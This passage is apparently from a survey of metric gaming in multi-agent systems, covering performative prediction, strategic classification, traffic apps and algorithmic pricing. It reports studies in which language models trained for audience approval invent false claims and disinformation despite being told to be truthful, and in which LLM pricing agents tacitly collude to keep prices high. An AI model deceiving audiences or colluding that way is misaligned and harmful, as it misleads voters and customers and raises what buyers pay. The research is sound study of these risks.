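Authors also compete directly for approval when customers choose between products or voters choose between candidates. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win such contests. Their models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. A model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or story, and twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, said which they preferred and why.

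El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons. They compared the trained model with the original on 1,024 new items for each task and used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content.

The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% boost in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. In the sales and election pairs, the two figures come from different models or training methods. The next table covers only models trained with text feedback, so each row describes a single model. An untrained model would win 50% of choices against itself.

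| Task and model | Choices won against the untrained model | Misleading or false content before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

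Deception rose in five of the six rows, although the prompts told the models to be truthful. In one example, a trained model invented a silicone material for a watch case. In another, it raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The increases varied widely in size. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose by 14%, from about 23 to 27 out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49, which is much harder to attribute to chance, yet the same training made Llama's posts more accurate.

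El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by traits such as age and income instead of by biographies. Training still made the models more persuasive. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language increased again, by averages of 18.0% and 19.3%, but election disinformation didn't change on average. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media, which had increased with the original audience, fell slightly. The gains in persuasiveness were more consistent across audiences. Real people who were shown pairs of sales pitches chose the trained Llama model's pitches 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% in the simulation.

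El and Zou conclude that market competition risks becoming a race to the bottom, but their training method involves very little competition. The audience compared two versions of a pitch, both written by the same model, and no rival learned from the results and changed its own pitches in response. A company with no competitors could do the same by showing two advertisements to a focus group and keeping the more popular one. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the single-agent baseline, in which optimising for an audience's approval can increase deception when the audience can't check the facts.

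One of their comparisons hints at what would happen if two competing sellers both used trained models. In sales, Llama trained with text feedback won 55.9% of choices against the untrained model but only 50.5% against a version trained without the audience's reasons. The sellers' gains would mostly cancel out, as the restaurants' did, but any extra false claims would remain. The simulated customers had to choose one of the two pitches, whereas real customers can buy nothing or avoid a seller who has misled them before, which could make deception less profitable.

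To test whether competition itself increases deception, researchers could train two sellers against each other, with each responding to the other's latest pitches. They could compare these sellers with one given the same amount of training on customers' ratings of its pitches alone.

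## Forecasters whose predictions change the outcome

Forecasters can change the outcomes they are trying to predict when people act on their forecasts. If a traffic app predicts a jam on a bridge, drivers avoid the bridge and the jam may not form. If a bank predicts that a borrower will default and charges more interest, the higher payments make default more likely. The metric is the size of the forecaster's errors, and the goal is to give people accurate information. A forecaster can game the metric by pushing the outcome towards something easier to predict. Several forecasters can also make one another's forecasts less accurate, even if none of them is gaming the metric.

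### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out the standard theory for a single forecaster. Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. Here the distribution is $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which depends on the parameters $\theta$ of the forecasting model in use. Once a model is in use, the data change and no longer fit it, so the forecaster retrains. If $L(\phi, \theta)$ is the average loss, or error, of a model $\phi$ on data from $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, then

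$$\theta_{\text{next}} = \arg\min_{\phi} L(\phi, \theta_{\text{now}})$$

The next model is the one with the lowest average loss on the data that the current model produced.

Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose chance of heads depends on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the coin lands heads 70% of the time if the forecast is 50%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the true chance. If the forecaster says 70%, heads comes up 74% of the time. If the forecaster retrains and says 74%, the true chance becomes 74.8%. Repeated retraining moves the forecast toward 75%, where it matches the true chance. They call such a forecast performatively stable, because retraining on the data it produces leaves it unchanged.

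A stable forecast doesn't necessarily have the lowest error. The stable forecast of 75% has an average squared error of 0.1875. If the forecaster says 83.3% instead, the true chance rises to 76.7% and the error falls to 0.1833. The forecast is now almost seven points too high, but the coin has become more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the overestimate adds. This is the performatively optimal forecast. If the goal is an honest probability, only the optimal forecaster is gaming the metric.

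Repeated retraining converges if outcomes respond weakly enough to the model. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most the distribution can shift per unit of change in the model, $\gamma$ the loss's minimum upward curvature, and $\beta$ the fastest its slope can change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. They also prove that stable and optimal models are close when $\varepsilon$ is small, so a weak response limits how much a forecaster can gain by gaming.

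When the outcome responds strongly to the forecast, there may be no stable forecast. Suppose the outcome is 1 if the forecast is one half or less, and 0 if it is higher. Retraining on the latest outcome then makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, note that sudden jumps like this are common. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and research they cite found that in Wisconsin the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

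Retraining on all past outcomes makes the swings smaller. In the same example, forecasts that start at 0 become 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, approaching 1/2. Farina and Perdomo prove a more general result for "no-regret" methods, whose long-run average loss is no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. A forecaster who picks at random among all the models such a method has produced is stable on average, however sharply outcomes respond to the forecasts.

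### Rivals who exaggerate less

Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, extended the theory to several forecasters, such as mapping apps whose forecasts jointly affect travel times. They write the slope of forecaster $i$'s expected loss as

$$\nabla_i \mathcal{L}_i = P_i + Q_i$$

where $P_i$ is the effect of changing the forecast while the data stay the same, and $Q_i$ is the effect that comes through the change in the data. At a stable equilibrium, $P_i = 0$ for everyone, because each forecaster treats the data as given. At a Nash equilibrium, $P_i + Q_i = 0$, because each also takes into account its own influence on the data.

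To see why the difference matters, suppose that several forecasters predict the same coin flip and split the original influence equally. With two forecasters, each extra point in one forecast adds 0.1 points to the true chance.

| | Forecast | True chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| One forecaster, optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% |
| Two rivals, Nash equilibrium | 78.6% | 75.7% |
| Ten rivals, Nash equilibrium | 75.6% | 75.1% |
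| Any number, stable equilibrium | 75% | 75% |

Rivalry reduces gaming here because a forecaster who exaggerates bears the whole loss of accuracy but shares the benefit of a more predictable coin with its rivals. If the two rivals agreed on a forecast, they would go back to 83.3%. If one had three times as much influence as the other, it would forecast 80.5% and the other 77.3%, and the true chance would be 75.9%.

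The result depends on newcomers taking influence from existing forecasters. If a second forecaster instead adds as much influence as the first had, both say 100% when the true chance is 90%, a larger exaggeration than the lone forecaster makes.

To reach a Nash equilibrium, a forecaster has to know or estimate how its own forecasts change the outcome, for instance by making small random changes to them and observing the results. Narang and colleagues tried this in a simulation of Uber and Lyft setting prices in Boston. Total revenue was somewhat higher at the Nash equilibrium than at the stable one. A platform that accounted for the effects of prices on demand did better still if its rival ignored them altogether. The researchers used real ride data but assumed that a 50% price rise would cut demand by 75%.

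### Too many forecasters moving too fast

These equilibria matter only if forecasters reach them. The following is an illustration, not a model from the literature. Each of $n$ identical traffic apps forecasts the delay on a bridge, and drivers respond so that the actual delay is $a - b \times$ (the sum of the forecasts). After each rush hour, every app moves its forecast $f$ a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the actual delay:

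$$f_{t+1} = f_t + \eta\,(a - bn f_t - f_t)$$

The forecasts are right when $f = a/(1+bn)$. Each round multiplies their distance from that value by $1 - \eta(1+bn)$, so they settle only if $\eta(1+bn)$ is less than 2. With $b = 1$, the speed $\eta$ must be below 1 for one app and below 0.5 for three.

Suppose that $a$ is 40 minutes and $\eta$ is 0.6. A single app that starts a minute too high forecasts 21 minutes, then 19.8, then 20.04, and soon settles at 20. Three apps that each start a minute too high forecast 11, 8.6, 12.0 and 7.3, moving further from the correct value of 10 each time. None of the apps is gaming the metric, since each is only correcting its latest error.

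If the apps have different speeds $\eta_i$, all below 2, they settle only if

$$b\sum_i \frac{\eta_i}{2-\eta_i} < 1$$

Three apps that each have a speed of 0.45 give 0.87, and their forecasts settle. Speeds of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.95 have the same average but give 1.13, so the forecasts don't settle. The fast app's forecasts would have settled if it were alone, but it uses most of the margin for error that all three share.

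Because this model is linear, forecasts that are too fast swing more and more widely, eventually reaching absurd values such as negative delays. Chaos requires a nonlinear rule, which can stop the swings from growing without limit.

### From swings to chaos

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study such a rule. They imagine hedge funds that predict a price from economic data and move the price by trading on their predictions. If $x$ is the data and $\theta^i$ the weights that fund $i$ puts on each feature of the data, the price is

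$$y = \Big\langle \theta^0 - \sum_i \lambda_i \theta^i,\; x \Big\rangle + \text{noise}$$

Here $\theta^0$ describes how the price would depend on the data without the funds, and $\lambda_i$ is fund $i$'s influence, which might reflect its capital. The more weight the funds give to a feature, the less that feature raises the price. Each fund's weights add up to 1. In every round, a fund multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta_i g}$, where $g$ is the slope of its squared error with respect to that weight, and then rescales the weights to restore their sum to 1. A larger learning rate $\eta_i$ makes the weights change faster.

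In this model, stable and optimal forecasts are the same, so nobody gains by steering the price. Piliouras and Yu prove that, under some technical conditions, the funds reach the stable point if their learning rates are small enough relative to their influence. The rates can differ as long as the ratio of the fastest to the slowest is bounded, and the funds can start from any positive weights.

Their second theorem covers the case of two features, where all funds have the same learning rate. However small that rate is, the system becomes chaotic once the funds' total influence is large enough. Chaotic here means Li-Yorke chaos, in which there is an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate. The system also has cycles of every length.

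In their simulated example, the stable weight on the first feature is 0.7. If all the funds start with the same weight $p$ on this feature and $L$ is their total influence, the next weight is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,e^{20\eta(1+L)(p-0.7)}}$$

With a learning rate of 0.05, a starting weight of 0.2 and a total influence of 4, the weight goes to 0.75, then 0.70, and stays there. With a total influence of 14, it goes to 0.998, 0.838, 0.394, 0.985 and 0.472, and never settles. At some values in between, it swings regularly. With eight funds that each have an influence of 1, the weight settles at 0.7, but adding a ninth makes it alternate between about 0.57 and 0.83. In the simulations, chaos persisted when the funds had only noisy estimates of the slope.

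A single fund with an influence of 14 would behave exactly the same way, so the chaos doesn't require rivalry. But when there are several funds, each may be cautious enough for its own size while their combined influence is too large. This resembles Manheim's accidental steering, in which no agent can see how close the total is to the threshold.

The total influence among forecasters is a good guide to whether their predictions settle only if every forecaster affects every other. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, distinguishes banks that compete for one pool of customers from banks that each have their own customers, who also watch what other banks do. In *The Reflexivity Threshold*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) build a matrix of how strongly each forecaster affects itself and each of the others. They prove that full retraining settles if the matrix's spectral radius,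 roughly the factor by which a disturbance grows each round in the long run, is below 1. If each of four forecasters affects only the next one in a ring, with strength $c$, retraining settles for any $c$ below 1. If all four affect one another and themselves equally, the guarantee holds only for $c$ below 0.25. An earlier condition from Narang and colleagues, which combines all the effects into a single number, guarantees stability in the ring only for $c$ below 0.5.

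Mahrous and Di Pietro construct cases above the threshold in which every learner that relies on local information keeps accumulating losses for a long time. Some systems above the threshold can still settle. The three traffic apps, for example, have a spectral radius of 3 but settle if each moves its prediction less than halfway towards the latest outcome.

### Learners who chase each other

Rival forecasters can all be right at once, but in a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, and learning may never settle even when both players are cautious. Suppose one player of rock-paper-scissors has been favouring rock. The opponent learns to play paper, the first player switches to scissors, the opponent switches to rock, and they keep countering each other until the first player is back to rock. The only equilibrium is for both to play each move at random a third of the time.

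*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that this happens with a large family of methods that gradually shift towards whatever has been working. From almost any starting point, the players return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often. The cycling continues even if the two players use different methods from this family. The theorem assumes that learning is continuous, without the large steps that made the traffic apps overshoot.

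Over time, each player still uses each move about a third of the time, although the current strategy keeps changing. Farina and Perdomo's no-regret result, which also holds for several forecasters, guarantees stability only in this averaged sense. That may be enough for an organisation willing to choose at random among its old models, but it doesn't help someone who needs today's forecast to stay valid tomorrow.

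### When the slower side leads

Most models of strategic classification have the decision-maker announce a rule and the people being classified respond. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that the order depends on which side updates faster. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers can tailor their emails to it. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, tailoring emails to the current filter is pointless because that filter will soon be replaced. The spammers do better to send emails that will make the filter retrain in their favor. The slower side therefore becomes the leader in the Stackelberg game. The paper proves that play approaches the equilibrium in which the slower side leads, provided the difference in speed is large enough and the learning methods are suitable.

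Both sides can benefit when the people being scored move first. In one example, a school predicts applicants' results from a feature that applicants can inflate by up to 2 units. Suppose the feature would have a weight of 1 if nobody inflated it. If everyone inflates it by $m$, the school's most accurate rule gives it a weight of $1/(1+m^2)$, so applicants gain $m/(1+m^2)$.

| | School updates slowly | School updates quickly |
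|---|---|---|
| Inflation by each applicant | 2 | 1 |
| Weight on the feature | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Applicants' gain | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| School's loss beyond unavoidable noise | 0.40 | 0.25 |

When the school is slow, applicants take its rule as given and inflate as much as they can. When it is fast, they know that more inflation will reduce the weight on the feature, so they stop at 1. A faster school halves the gaming, and everyone is better off. The example leaves out a constant term, which the school could use to subtract the inflation when everyone inflates equally. But Zrnic and colleagues also prove that neither side does worse when the applicants lead in a logistic regression model where only the undeserving manipulate.

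The more serious limitation is that the model treats all the applicants as a single player. One applicant among thousands has almost no effect on the weight, so each would still gain by inflating as much as possible. If they all did, the weight would fall to 0.2 and the benefit of a faster school would disappear. Applicants would have to coordinate to keep that benefit.

Some people coordinate against fast algorithms, though this doesn't always benefit everyone. Zrnic and colleagues cite research on ride-hailing drivers who sometimes log off together. The resulting shortage causes the platform's algorithm to raise fares, and the drivers log back on to collect them.

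### Evidence from traffic

Apart from the Wisconsin schools and the ride-hailing drivers, all the results so far are theorems, worked examples or simulations. Navigation apps are the most obvious place to look for more field evidence, because millions of drivers follow their advice and several companies direct drivers on the same roads.

Google Research ran an experiment in ten major US cities in which its navigation platform coordinated a small share of trips to spread them out. Driving speeds improved measurably across the cities. An app's advice can therefore change the traffic it predicts, as the theory assumes. But the experiment involved one platform working to reduce congestion, so it provides little evidence about rivals that react to one another.

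In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome using real route recommendations from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. They varied the share of drivers who followed the recommendations. When everyone did, the number of different road segments in use fell by 4% to 14% in heavy traffic. In Rome, emissions fell at first as more drivers used the apps, but with four of the six services they eventually rose above the level with no apps, by up to 9.1%. In Milan, some services cut emissions by about a fifth even when everyone used them.

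Advice that helps one driver can become less useful when many others follow it. Mixing navigation apps made little difference, perhaps because their routes overlapped by 76% on average. By design, the simulation used routes based on typical traffic, so the apps never reacted to the congestion they caused. It therefore shows an externality between drivers, but not the overshooting that can happen when forecasters keep correcting their errors.

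Garjani, Cherukuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks* that earlier studies found real-time guidance can make traffic oscillate. They work out what information a traffic authority could give drivers to prevent this on parallel roads between two places, and test the idea numerically. To find out whether competition between apps makes real traffic less stable, researchers would need records of how several apps' forecasts changed on the same roads, and a comparison with roads where drivers relied on only one app.

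## Sellers whose prices are set by algorithms

In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook that cost $35.54 used. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out the cause by watching the prices, as he describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and a few hours later the other raised its price to 1.270589 times the first's. Eisen guesses that the second seller didn't have the book and planned to buy the first seller's copy if anyone placed an order.

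Each full cycle multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.27. At one cycle a day, a price of $135 reaches the peak of $23,698,655.93 in about 51 days. After somebody noticed, the two prices fell to $106.23 and $134.97.

Neither rule would have made prices keep rising if the rival's price had been fixed. Against a constant price of $100, the first seller would always have charged $99.83 and the second $127.06. Prices rose without limit only because the two multipliers multiplied to more than 1. If the second seller had also slightly undercut its rival, prices would have drifted down towards zero.

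The booksellers probably gained nothing, but algorithms that respond to each other can also settle on high, profitable prices. The metric here is profit, and the goal is for firms to offer buyers something better or cheaper, which is how they earn more in a competitive market. Sellers game the metric when they earn more by competing less. A seller without rivals charges the monopoly price. Rivals normally push that price down, but algorithms may prevent this.

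### How high prices hold without an agreement

Tacit collusion means that sellers keep prices high without agreeing to, because each expects the others to punish a price cut. Most of the experiments below use the same simulated market. A unit costs 1 to make, and buyers can choose any seller's product or buy nothing. A cheaper product attracts more buyers but not all of them. With two sellers and 100 potential buyers, the profits per period are as follows.

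| | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge the monopoly price, 1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| First cuts to 1.66, second stays at 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

If the market opened only once, cutting would pay, and 1.47 is the only price at which neither seller wants to move. In a market that opens repeatedly, the second seller can answer a cut by charging 1.47 from then on. The first seller gains 7.4 once and loses 11.5 in every later period. Let $\delta$ be how much a seller values next period's profit relative to this period's, and let $\pi^D$, $\pi^M$ and $\pi^N$ be the profits from cutting, from the monopoly price and from the competitive price. Cutting doesn't pay if

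$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi^D-\pi^M}{\pi^D-\pi^N} = \frac{41.2-33.8}{41.2-22.3} \approx 0.39$$

Punishing a price cut with a single period at 1.47, followed by a return to 1.92, is enough to deter it if $\delta$ is above 0.65. With four sellers, the threshold for permanent punishment rises from 0.39 to 0.56, because a seller that cuts its price has more rivals to take customers from. The condition has to hold for every seller, so one impatient seller can bring prices down for all of them.

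### Algorithms that learned to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning algorithms find such strategies by themselves. They used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much each price is worth in the long run in each situation. A situation here is the set of prices that the sellers charged last time. After charging price $p$ in situation $s$, earning $\pi$ and arriving in situation $s'$, the algorithm updates the entry:

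$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\,\big[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\big]$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how fast new experience replaces old. The algorithm often tries prices at random early on, and later it mostly picks the price with the highest value. Because the value includes future profits, the algorithm can in principle learn that a price cut raises profit now but lowers it later.

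Calvano and colleagues measured the result with a profit index,

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the sellers' average profit. The index is 0 at competitive profits and 1 at monopoly profits, so an average profit of 28 in the market above gives 0.5. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them about collusion.

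High prices could also mean that the algorithms had failed to learn how to compete. To test this, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price. The rival cut its price too, and after a limited period of punishment both gradually returned to the high price. The same general pattern appeared with more sellers and with sellers whose costs or demand differed, but all the sellers in a market still used the same kind of algorithm.

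Learning of this kind can be extremely slow. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, ran seven standard learning methods against each other in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. When neither seller used its rival's price to learn, the market took a median of 600,000 periods to settle, which is 68 years if prices change every hour. A firm could train its algorithm in a simulation first, but it would have to guess how its rivals will behave.

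Not all learning algorithms collude. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings that didn't involve a method called UCB had reached competitive prices, while two UCB sellers stayed close to the highest price allowed. Collusion is hard in this market because the cheapest seller takes every sale, so these results don't contradict those of Calvano and colleagues, but they make it risky to generalise from Q-learning.

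### Language models as sellers

Language models need no such training period, so Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put them in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In a baseline with no rival, GPT-4 found roughly the monopoly price within 100 periods in all three runs.

Two copies of GPT-4 then competed for 300 periods. In each period, each copy saw the last 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, along with notes it had written to itself. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or price wars. One version of the instructions added that the seller shouldn't take actions that "undermine profitability", and the other added that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales.

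Both sets of instructions led to prices above the competitive level in 21 runs each. Sellers using the first set earned close to monopoly profits. The second set led to an average price of 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. A merchant choosing between them would have little reason to suspect that one is worse for customers.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether the notes influenced prices. They rewound runs to an early period, replaced the seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the seller set a price again. Prices rose by an average of 0.039, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by nearly the same amount. Only 239 of the more than 88,000 sentences in the original notes mentioned price wars, so those sentences can explain only part of the behaviour.

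Telling the sellers that earlier profit is better than later profit should have weakened collusion, since impatient sellers have less to fear from punishment. But the average price barely changed, and price wars appeared in the notes 1.7 times as often. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the model consider it more.

A repeat of the experiment in February 2026 used GPT-5.2 with the first set of instructions. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.2, which gives an index of 0.43. The newer model still colluded, in the loose sense economists use, but less completely than GPT-4 had.

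### When the sellers differ

When Fish and colleagues gave the two sellers different instructions, both still charged more than the competitive price. The seller whose instructions mentioned undercutting charged less than its rival and earned more. Differences between sellers can therefore change which one earns more without bringing prices down to the competitive level.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied one difference at a time in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, mostly with sellers based on the open model DeepSeek-R1.

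| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on rivals' past prices than the other | 7% |
| Language model and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| Larger and smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |

They conclude that collusion is fragile when sellers differ in patience or data. But having one fewer patient seller could explain the result for patience, even if the difference between the sellers had no effect of its own. Two short-sighted sellers charged about the competitive price, so the mixed pair's 10% is close to the midpoint between 0% and 22%. The result for data is more informative, because a seller that can't see its rival's prices can't reliably punish a price cut. The Q-learner may have disrupted collusion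 because it didn't respond to the language model's attempts to keep prices high.

The figures for three or more sellers are also hard to compare with those for two, because the competitive price falls as sellers join. In the simulated market described earlier, the monopoly price is 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 54% above it with four. If Keppo and colleagues' market is similar, an 11% increase with four sellers is a smaller share of what collusion could achieve than the same increase would be with two.

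Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, mixed models from different companies in markets of four sellers. The models were cheap versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek, set to use as little reasoning as possible. When all four sellers used the same model, the profit index averaged 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. GPT's low score came from overpricing rather than hard competition. Its prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly price that buyers left the market, which hurt both buyers and sellers.

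| Mixed market | Profit index | Average of the matching same-model markets |
|---|---|---|
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| One of each of the four models | 0.02 | 0.40 |

The direction of the effect depended on which models were present. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Both lowered their prices for about 30 periods and then almost stopped changing them, so markets that started at higher prices tended to settle at higher prices. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices settled at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. The sellers nevertheless described this in their notes as a stable cooperative outcome. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep prices from settling in nearly every market they joined.

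The model that kept prices up gained less than the model that undercut it. In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged an average of 1.85 and DeepSeek 1.79. That six-cent difference gave the DeepSeek sellers an index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the Gemini sellers.

Lee ran each combination only 20 times. After correction for testing seven mixtures, only the result for the market with all four models remained statistically significant, and only on one of two tests. The ranking of these small models will also soon be outdated. The finding that a single participant can determine the price level for everyone seems more likely to last.

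The same language model can behave differently depending on how a firm uses it. Bichler and colleagues found that sellers kept prices high when they chose one price each period after reading the raw history of both sellers' prices. When they instead chose a set of probabilities every 25 periods, based on a summary of their own profits, prices moved towards the competitive level. In one pairing of the two kinds of seller, the first kind held a high price and the second undercut it. The first then sometimes lowered its price briefly to win customers before raising it again. A regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions would miss these differences.

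### Threats or inertia

Several economists doubt that high prices in these simulations reflect collusion. Lee reports that Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, and separately Arnoud den Boer and colleagues, showed that algorithms can end up at high prices because they haven't explored enough. Suppose two sellers start high and each tries a lower price only when the other happens to be cutting too. Neither discovers that cutting alone would raise its profit. The price stays high without any threat of punishment, so a smarter rival could safely undercut it.

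For Q-learning sellers, the best answer to this objection is the forced price cut, because the rival responded with a price war. The objection is stronger for language models. Once Lee's markets had settled, a Gemini seller that a rival had just undercut lowered its price in the next period only 22% of the time, and a Claude seller 18%. Fish and colleagues found that their sellers did follow a rival's price down, but only slightly. Under the instructions that led to higher prices, a rival's cut of 10 cents was associated with a cut of about 1 cent in the next period.

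In the two-seller example, if one seller cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66, the other would lower its price by less than 3 cents by that estimate, while the theory calls for a drop to 1.47. The estimate comes from ordinary price movements and may understate the reaction to a large cut. But it suggests that language models may be passing up price cuts to avoid a price war that wouldn't happen.

Keppo and colleagues point out that buyers pay the same whether prices are high because sellers explore too little or because threats hold them up. The cause does affect what better algorithms would do. If sellers explore too little, better algorithms may bring prices down. In Bichler and colleagues' market, two sellers each used the rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned, and they reached competitive prices within 10,000 periods. If threats hold prices up, better algorithms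 may make the threats more effective.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of the stations that bought it, so they looked for stations whose pricing behaviour changed abruptly. Most of the changes happened around 2017.

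Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from those that don't. For instance, a station might adopt it because it expects competition to ease, in which case its margins would have risen anyway. The researchers therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations, reasoning that a headquarters' decision depends less on conditions around any one station.

| Local market | Change in margins |
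|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No increase |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | Up 28% |

The 28% comes from a 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues, and the published version has the same pattern. The first row is a rare single-agent baseline from a real market. The gain for pairs of adopters seems to come from weaker competition between them, because stations without local rivals didn't benefit, as they should have if the software raised margins simply by judging demand better.

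The study inferred adoption from prices and did not observe the algorithms, so it does not establish how competition weakened. The software might have learned to punish price cuts, or both stations might have used rules that happened to match each other's prices. The middle row shows that margins did not change when only one station adopted, which gives some hope that variety protects buyers. However, fewer buyers have that protection as more stations adopt.

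### When one seller is faster

Prices can also rise when sellers neither collude nor fail to learn. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) studied hourly data from five large online retailers. They found that each retailer changed prices at regular intervals, some more often than others. The faster retailers also seemed to use automatic rules that reacted to rivals' prices.

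Suppose two online shops sell similar e-books that cost nothing to deliver. A shop that charges $p$ while its rival charges $r$ sells $12 - p + 0.8r$ copies. If both set their prices at the same time, each charges 10 and earns 100. Suppose instead that one shop changes its price once a week and the other can respond within the hour. The fast shop's best response is to charge $6 + 0.4r$, where $r$ is the slow shop's price.

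| | Slow shop | Fast shop |
|---|---|---|
| Price, same speed | 10 | 10 |
| Profit, same speed | 100 | 100 |
| Price, different speeds | 12.35 | 10.94 |
| Profit, different speeds | 104 | 120 |

The slow shop knows that its rival will undercut it anyway, but that the rival will charge more if the slow shop does. It therefore sets a higher price and accepts losing some customers. Like the spam filters that update less often than spammers, the slow shop becomes the leader in a Stackelberg game. Both shops earn more and buyers pay more, although each shop is only choosing its best response and neither is threatening the other.

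Each shop would rather be the one that can change its prices faster, so both have a reason to buy better technology. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) describes how a faster firm discourages a slower one from competing on price just by being able to undercut it.

The petrol data don't fully fit this mechanism. If software makes a station faster, one adopter in a pair should have been enough to raise margins. Perhaps the software did little to speed up stations' responses, or the effect was too small to detect. Brown and MacKay's model may also suit online shops better, since some automate their pricing while others update prices on a fixed schedule.

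### What the law can reach

American antitrust law generally requires an agreement between competitors. High prices alone aren't illegal, and neither is watching a rival's price and responding to it. The law therefore applies to pricing algorithms most easily when several firms share software or data.

The largest such case concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that renters sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators in late 2022 and early 2023, alleging that the software enabled landlords to collude. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million. According to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the settling companies deny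 wrongdoing but have agreed to change their practices, and the court has not decided who was right.

The federal government brought its own case in North Carolina. RealPage and the property manager Willow Bridge have both settled with it, according to Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*. A group of states argues that RealPage's federal settlement doesn't end their claims, as Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports. Keppo and colleagues think their result on unequal data supports the government's theory that sharing information helped landlords coordinate. But their experiment only compared how much two sellers knew about each other's prices, and it had no shared adviser like RealPage.

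In 2025, New York and California passed laws that directly address shared pricing software. New York's law covers rental housing and targets software that gathers data from several landlords and recommends rents to them. California's law applies to all industries. It forbids using a common pricing algorithm as part of an anticompetitive agreement, and forbids coercing other firms into adopting the prices such an algorithm recommends.

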